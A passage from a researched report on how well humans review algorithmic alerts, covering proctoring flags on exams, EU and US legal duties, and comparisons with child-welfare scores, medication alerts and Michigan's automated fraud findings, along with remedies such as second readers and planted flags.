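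| First sold or put into service in the EU on or after December 2, 2027 | Immediately |
| Older, but with a significant design change on or after that date | From the change |
| Older and unchanged, intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |
| Older and unchanged, for other users | Never, unless the design changes significantly |

Whether the delay applies depends on when the vendor first sold that type and model in the EU, so a university that buys an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 would still benefit. But vendors update their software often, and there could be disputes about which updates count as significant.

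It is also unclear which universities count as public authorities. In the Amsterdam case, both sides accepted that the university used Proctorio for a task involving public authority. That was a point of data-protection law, but it suggests that at least some public universities would have to comply by 2030. A private university using the same software might have no such deadline.

Until December 2027, the main duty in the Act that affects reviewers is Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. It originally required organizations to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently. The European Union relaxed this duty in July 2026, so organizations must now "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A university may well comply by offering instructors a suitable optional course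 on proctoring flags, even if the instructor who reviews Ines's recording skipped it.

### Complaints in England and Wales

In England and Wales, students who have completed their university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). It mainly considers whether the university followed its rules and reached a reasonable decision. Its decision on the two students with matching exam answers, for instance, was based on how the university had handled the case, not on whether they had colluded.

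The OIA also checks evidence. For example, it compared a student's supposed admission of AI use with the interview transcript. Those cases did not involve proctoring flags, but the same approach would help Ines if her university had ignored her permission to read aloud or misreported what she said in a meeting. It would help her less if the university had followed every step and considered her explanation but misread the video.

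### Hearings at public and private universities in the US

*AI Proctoring*, a 2023 article by Mita in a US law journal, describes a student, Dana Jo, whose situation resembled Ines's. Dana Jo read an exam question aloud, the software flagged her, and she received an academic infraction that threatened the scholarship she relied on for food and rent. The university removed the infraction only after she contacted its administrators and the vendor herself. Mita argues that federal privacy laws do not effectively protect students from this kind of surveillance.

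A student who wants to challenge such a finding in court has different rights at public and private universities. Public universities are part of government, so the Constitution's guarantee of due process binds them. In *Dixon v. Alabama State Board of Education* (1961), a federal appeals court held that a public college must give students notice and some opportunity for a hearing before expelling them for misconduct. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court set a lower minimum for public school suspensions of up to ten days. The school must tell students what they are accused of and, if they deny it, explain the evidence and let them give their side. Neither ruling settles whether a university must explain how software produced a flag.

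Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much more a student is owed. They weigh what the student stands to lose, the burden on the institution, the risk of a wrong decision, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk. The last two factors give a student the best grounds to challenge the quality of the review. The results of Duolingo's experiment, for example, would support a request for a second reviewer or for the full recording instead of clips.

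Courts are usually reluctant to reweigh the evidence, and they may not need to if the institution has evidence beyond the flag. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order a public high school to undo its punishment of a student for using AI in a history project. Turnitin had flagged the work, but the teacher had also found that the student spent about 52 minutes in the document, compared with seven to nine hours for most classmates, and that the project cited books that didn't exist. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether Turnitin's result would have been enough alone.

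There was no known corroborating evidence in the Broward College case, but the student, who attended a public college, was able to explain herself to the dean and the instructor. A court applying *Goss* would ask whether she had that chance, and would probably not decide for itself whether her glances suggested cheating.

The due-process guarantee does not bind private universities. Students there usually rely on contract law or on state rules that require universities to follow their own procedures. In *Tedeschi v. Wagner College* (1980), New York's highest court held that a private college must substantially follow its published procedures for suspending or expelling students. A private university that promises in its handbook not to decide a case on a flag alone may therefore have to keep that promise. If it promises only that an instructor will "review" the flag, a student may have no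 remedy when the review lasts ten seconds.

In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a prominent US proctoring case, a federal court in Ohio held that the public university had violated a student's constitutional rights by scanning his bedroom before an exam. The ruling restricts how a university may collect recordings, but not how reviewers judge them.

### How a regulator could test a review

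A university can document that it has a trained reviewer and that the student had a chance to respond. A court or regulator can easily check these records, but they don't show whether the reviewer can recognize a false flag. Duolingo's proctors were trained specialists with the authority to reject any flag, so the company could probably have met the staffing duty in Article 26 even while its proctors accepted half of the fake flags.

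Better evidence would include how long reviewers watched, how often they rejected flags, and whether they treated some groups of students differently. Universities may not have these records, since a dashboard may show only that someone opened a session. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control those logs. That will help only if the system records what the reviewer did as well as what the software flagged.

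A regulator could go further and require planted flags, as in Duolingo's experiment. This would burden a small university, and instructors might resent being tested secretly. Vendors and large testing companies would be better suited to it, since they have many reviewers and can plant the flags in old sessions without risk to students. A university that leaves review to individual instructors could instead show them staged recordings during training, including some of honest students who think aloud, and record how many of those students they would refer.

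## What does this case share with human review of other algorithmic alerts?

Hospitals, child-protection agencies and benefit offices also rely on people to check automated alerts, and researchers know more about how well those people do this than about how well instructors review proctoring flags. Reviewers sometimes dismiss valid alerts and sometimes accept wrong ones. Doctors dismiss most warnings about the drugs they prescribe, including some that matter, while benefit staff in Michigan let thousands of wrong fraud findings stand. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania, however, corrected many of their software's errors.

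### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong risk scores

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, software has given workers a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare services. For a time, a fault made the software read some of these records as zero, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high.

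De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions in 11,802 cases, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. The highest scores came with a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the label. They could tell to some extent when the label was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of the cases that had it by mistake. Some of those cases may have needed investigation for other reasons, since workers investigated about 45% of cases overall.

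Workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited and for only 15% of the others, so the workers had good reason to disregard the score. When a score was too high, workers hardly corrected it unless it was in the top band. A false flag is also an overestimate, so this result is more relevant to Ines than the workers' success with low scores.

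De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still consult the call and the family's full records, where the correct entries remained. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. An instructor who doubts a flag on Ines has no such entry to look up.

### Doctors who override medication alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about possible dangers, such as drug interactions. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert and continue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46% to 96%. Experts who checked the overrides considered 29% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study.

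In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) counted 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions over two years at a teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Doctors overrode 88% of them, although they had to type a reason and a password each time. Half of the alerts concerned two blood thinners. The software raised this alert whenever a doctor ordered both within seven days of each other, even if the patient stopped one before starting the other. Pharmacists checked 8,159 overrides of this alert and found both treatments still active in only 88 (1.1%).

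The pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides and advised a change in 3.2%, so the doctors were usually right to override. But for alerts about combining a cholesterol drug with certain antibiotics, the pharmacists advised a change in 12.6% of the overrides they reviewed, over ten times the rate for blood thinners. Doctors overrode 87% of the cholesterol drug alerts, close to the 92% for blood thinners. They seem to have dismissed the more useful warnings almost as readily as the less useful ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit in this way.

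Removing trivial alerts doesn't fully solve the problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered US primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers then sampled overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged about a third of them inappropriate. That share may well be lower among typical clinicians.

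An alert can also be accurate but irrelevant. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one system had appropriate content, but many didn't matter for the particular patient. A flag that correctly records Ines's glance at the wall is likewise accurate but irrelevant.

### Benefit-fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It compared what claimants said with what their employers reported, and it could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement. The agency established over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015), a radio network. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment.

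The agency later reviewed 62,784 findings from the period up to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

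A higher figure of 93% also circulates, but it comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that the investigators helped, but the cases that reached them may already have been stronger. Either way, almost 10,000 wrong findings got through some form of human involvement. *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on these cases by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, traced 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March then appeared to have been paid while unemployed. Investigators who relied on the averages could not have noticed the mistake.

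The original documents, which would have been better evidence, were often no longer available for one type of older case, according to a 2014 consultant's report quoted in Government Technology. The agency had assigned two people to those cases.

Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but they hadn't intended to commit fraud. The computer had found a real discrepancy, and the agency had treated it as proof of intent.

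### Why some reviewers accept too much and others ignore too much

| | Child-welfare scores | Medication alerts | Michigan fraud findings | Exam flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | A score on nearly every case | About 50 "very severe" alerts a day in Leuven | Over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014 | Dozens to hundreds per class and exam |
| How common true cases are | 44% of investigations led to services or concerned a family with an open case | Pharmacists objected to 3% of the overrides they checked | The agency reversed 70% of the findings it reviewed | Unknown, but probably rare among flags for glances and noise |
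| Independent information | The call and the full records | The patient and the medical chart | Often little beyond the wage report | The exam, the answers and the student, if the reviewer is the instructor |
| Do errors come to light? | Often, through a home visit or another call | Sometimes, through a pharmacist or harm to the patient | Seldom without an appeal | Seldom |
| Who pays for a wrong acceptance? | The family | The patient, who misses a suitable drug | The claimant | The student |
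| Who pays for a wrong dismissal? | The child | The patient | The state | Honest classmates and the university |

Doctors have many reasons to ignore alerts, which are frequent, mostly unhelpful, and question a decision they have just made with the patient's chart at hand. Michigan's investigators had reasons to accept theirs, because they often had nothing to check a finding against and the claimant bore the consequences if it was wrong. They would also rarely have learned of a mistake, since only about 7% of the fraud cases from this period went through an appeal.

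The consequences of the reviewer's easiest choice also matter. A doctor who overrides an alert gets the prescription they wanted. In Michigan, the computer had already started a fraud case, which would continue unless someone stopped it. An instructor who does nothing lets the flag lapse, which is consistent with the low review rate in the Iowa audit. The easiest choice changes once a vendor's employee has turned the flag into an incident report, or a university requires instructors to report every suspicion. Instructors would probably accept more wrong flags under those conditions, though nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements.

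Expertise has some influence too. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. It contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement when classifying images. AI aids also seem to have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, according to Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026).

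Reviewers may take more care when their mistakes have consequences for them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When their own money was at stake, participants with AI advice declined 7% of the time, overrode the advice more often, and were more accurate. But a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, so the evidence is mixed. An instructor who refers an honest student loses little besides the time spent on paperwork. The drop from 35% to 1% is also a reason to give reviewers a "can't tell" option and to treat that answer as a dismissal of the flag.

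### Does a rule requiring human review make things worse?

After the scandal, Michigan required staff to review every accusation of unemployment fraud, according to Bridge Michigan. In 2021, a lawyer for claimants told the outlet that people still called every day with similar problems. Michigan Public (2016) had reported that the state said a person had reviewed every automatic fraud flag since August 2015, but that many people involved in the process doubted this.

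In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for such oversight, and argues that these policies can do harm.

People mostly can't do what the rules expect of them when reviewing an algorithm's output. They follow wrong advice, override correct advice, and give extra weight to whatever the algorithm highlights, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this. Green adds that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

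Rules requiring human review can also make faulty tools look safe, because an agency can credit the algorithm when it works and blame the employee for its mistakes. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose such a system bear more responsibility than the detective who used it.

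Much of this applies to exams, where vendors and universities both leave the judgement to the instructor, who is then at fault when an honest student faces a hearing. The Amsterdam appeal court was likewise reassured by the university's visual check without examining, in its published reasoning, how well the check worked. One of Green's points fits less well. Universities adopted proctoring software because nobody has time to watch every student, not because it interprets glances better than instructors do, so an instructor who does watch may well be a better judge than the software.

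*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) offers the best evidence against Green's first objection. It reports a randomized trial in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The teams could see a risk score for about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random. Those children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the rest. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a modest change that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

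The teams investigated the same share of families as before, and they didn't simply pick the ones with the highest scores. With the score available, investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited. The score summed up the family's history but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from searching through old records, so they could concentrate on what had changed. They also estimated that the county would have done no better by following the score alone than the teams did with it, even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm.

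The trial shows that people can add something to an algorithm, but the conditions were unusually good. Workers had training, colleagues to debate with and information that the software lacked. An instructor reviewing flagged clips alone has none of these unless they look for them. The comparison with the algorithm alone was an estimate, because the law didn't allow the county to test the algorithm without human review.

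Green would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm in writing and show evidence that its form of review works, then get public approval. The Colorado trial is the kind of evidence this would require. Few universities could supply anything similar for their exam flags, so Green's criticism holds for those that present instructor review as a safeguard without having measured how well it works. Green would also leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, which would mean switching off flags for glances and background noise.

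Some of the criticism would remain even if reviewers never accepted a false flag. They would still be relying on recordings of students' bedrooms, and it would be harder to object to the recordings when the review worked so well.

### Judging before seeing the flag

The idea behind this remedy is that people who have already committed to a judgement will give less weight to the software's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which such interventions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions. But it also cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such interventions failed.

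People who judge a case before seeing an algorithm's output can still change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts gave their own assessment and then saw the AI's. On average they moved about halfway towards it, and further under time pressure. This shift isn't always a mistake, since the AI may be right, but it is consistent with the witness-statement experiment by Agudo and colleagues, where most of the benefit of judging first disappeared once participants could revise their answers. A university would therefore need to record the first judgement and ask for a reason if it changed.

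Exams also pose a practical problem, since instructors usually open a recording because it has flags. To hide the flags, someone would have to mix flagged clips with unflagged ones from the same exam. With equal numbers of each, the six hours of review in the medium load example would become twelve. Doing this only for the few students the instructor is inclined to refer, and having a colleague watch those clips, would take far less time. No one seems to have tried this kind of blind review on exam recordings.

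### Asking for a reason

A hospital in Shanghai shows how much it matters which choice requires a reason. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged in 2024. The hospital had three levels of alert:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
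|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 97% |

The levels covered different problems, so the extra work doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the doctors had to give a reason for rejecting a warning, which pushed them towards accepting it. The same rule for exam flags would push instructors towards accusing students. Leuven's doctors also had to type a reason, yet they overrode 88% of alerts, perhaps because a few words such as "no concurrent therapy" were enough.

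Universities should instead require instructors to give a reason for upholding a flag. A form could ask which innocent explanations the instructor considered and what in the recording or the answers rules them out. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. But people often found the most effective prompts frustrating.

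Requiring a written reason for each upheld flag would take little time. An instructor who upholds flags on five students and spends five minutes on each form would spend 25 minutes per exam. Duolingo's revised guidelines, which told proctors to reject a flag if the video showed nothing suspicious, are the closest thing to a test of this on exams. They didn't require a written reason, so the effect of requiring one is unknown.

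### A second reader

Pharmacists at Leuven are also second readers, but they check the alerts that doctors dismissed. Doctors accepted 79% of the pharmacists' recommendations, which changed about 360 prescriptions. The daily service, which also screens for other problems, takes half of one full-time job. The pharmacists see the doctor's reason before they decide, so their agreement with 97% of the dismissals they reviewed is not fully independent.

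In exam review, the greater need is to check the flags that an instructor wants to uphold. Suppose both readers have the error rates of Duolingo's proctors under the revised guidelines, who upheld 29% of fake flags and 87% of genuine ones, and a referral requires both to agree. If their errors are independent, the share of flags that lead to a referral is:

false flags: 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 8%

genuine flags: 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 76%

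Real readers would do worse than this with false flags. Two people who watch the same ambiguous clip under the same red label will often make the same mistake. If they always did, the second reader would catch no additional false flags, and 29% would still get through. The result depends on hiding the label and the first reader's opinion from the second reader.

The second reader also needs time. In Shanghai, a prescription went ahead if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, and pharmacists reviewed only 1.1% of the prescriptions the software flagged. When they objected, doctors dropped or changed the prescription 63% of the time.

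A second reading by a colleague would take 75 minutes per exam, at 15 minutes for each of five students. In 2021, ProctorU promised a check by two people, and Duolingo has several proctors judge the same test taker, but neither has published how many false flags a second reader catches.

### Planted flags

Airport security staff rarely see a real bomb, so they get little practice and almost no feedback. Most airports therefore use software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener at once whether they caught it. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that screeners at one large European airport missed about 12% of these images.

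About one image in six looked artificial, for example because the bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers had 83 screeners examine a sample and estimated that the miss rate would have been only about one percentage point higher without the misaligned images. The test therefore measures performance fairly well. The study didn't compare airports with and without planted images, so it can't show how much planting them improves detection.

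Airports plant realistic fake threats to find out what screeners miss, while Duolingo planted false flags to find out which ones proctors would wrongly accept. A university that used only the airports' method would teach its reviewers to expect cheating, which might lead them to accuse honest students more often. It would need staged recordings of both cheating and honest behavior, including some of students who, like Ines, think aloud.

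The recordings would cost money to produce, though a department could reuse them for years and several universities could share them. A department would learn little about any one instructor from the results. If someone upholds three of ten planted false flags, their true error rate could be from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). But a department with 30 instructors could learn a good deal about its process as a whole. Duolingo's experiment seems to be the only published one on exam flags, and its proctors got no immediate feedback.

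EU rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although little is known about how quickly performance declines. At two minutes per flag, an instructor would review ten flags in that time and need 18 such sessions for the medium load.

### Fewer flags

Hospitals have the most experience with cutting the number of alerts. One US medical centre had shown doctors an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. It then cut the volume by 75%, and doctors accepted more of the remaining alerts, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. In Leuven, fixing the blood thinner rule alone could remove up to half of the most serious alerts.

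Narrow alerts can work well. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports that the share of patients with bacterial sinusitis who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after one health system introduced an alert. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 63% of alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Overrides were more common where there had been more alerts. Looking at alerts more broadly, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that they improved prescribing in 8 of 13 randomized trials, but 10 of the trials didn't report whether patients were healthier.

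A university can turn off a type of flag for free. If half of the 180 flags in the medium load come from sound, dropping them would save three hours per exam and remove half of Ines's flags, but some students who get help by phone would escape notice. To decide whether a type of flag is worth keeping, the university could count how often it has led to an upheld finding and drop it if it almost never has. This would take little work if reviewers recorded their decisions, but the university would keep a useless type of flag if reviewers had wrongly upheld it.

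Organizations rarely reduce their alerts on their own. At the hospital studied in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the administration considered an alert successful if it worked as designed, regardless of how doctors responded, and retired few alerts. Some universities have reduced their proctoring flags, as Pittsburgh did by banning audio recording, but none seems to have published whether its reviews became more accurate afterward.

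### Where the comparison breaks down

Instructors set the exam and know the students, which no fraud investigator or hotline worker does. They can compare Tomas's answer after a suspicious glance with his work from the rest of the term and ask him about it. A hotline worker has to decide before anyone has spoken to the family. But instructors may also have disliked or distrusted a student for months, a history few doctors have with a patient whose prescription sets off an alert.

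The evidence also differs. A pharmacist can look up whether a patient is taking both drugs, and Michigan could have asked an employer which weeks someone had worked, but no record shows why Ines looked at the wall. Remedies that help people check facts may do less for reviewers who must guess a motive, so the hospital results probably overstate how well those remedies would work for flags about glances.

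Leniency is easier to justify for exam flags than for child-welfare reports, because wrongly dismissing a flag does less harm. An instructor's mistake lets a student keep an undeserved grade, but a child-welfare worker's may leave a child in danger, which justifies visiting many families who turn out to need no help. A visit also produces new evidence, while a referral may add nothing to the recording the instructor has already seen.

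Finally, an instructor can change the exam to permit some of the flagged behaviour, so that nobody has to review those flags, whereas a doctor can't choose patients whose drugs never interact. If students may use their notes, it doesn't matter whether Tomas was looking at his. Such an exam has to test something other than recall, and it doesn't prevent help from another person or an AI model.
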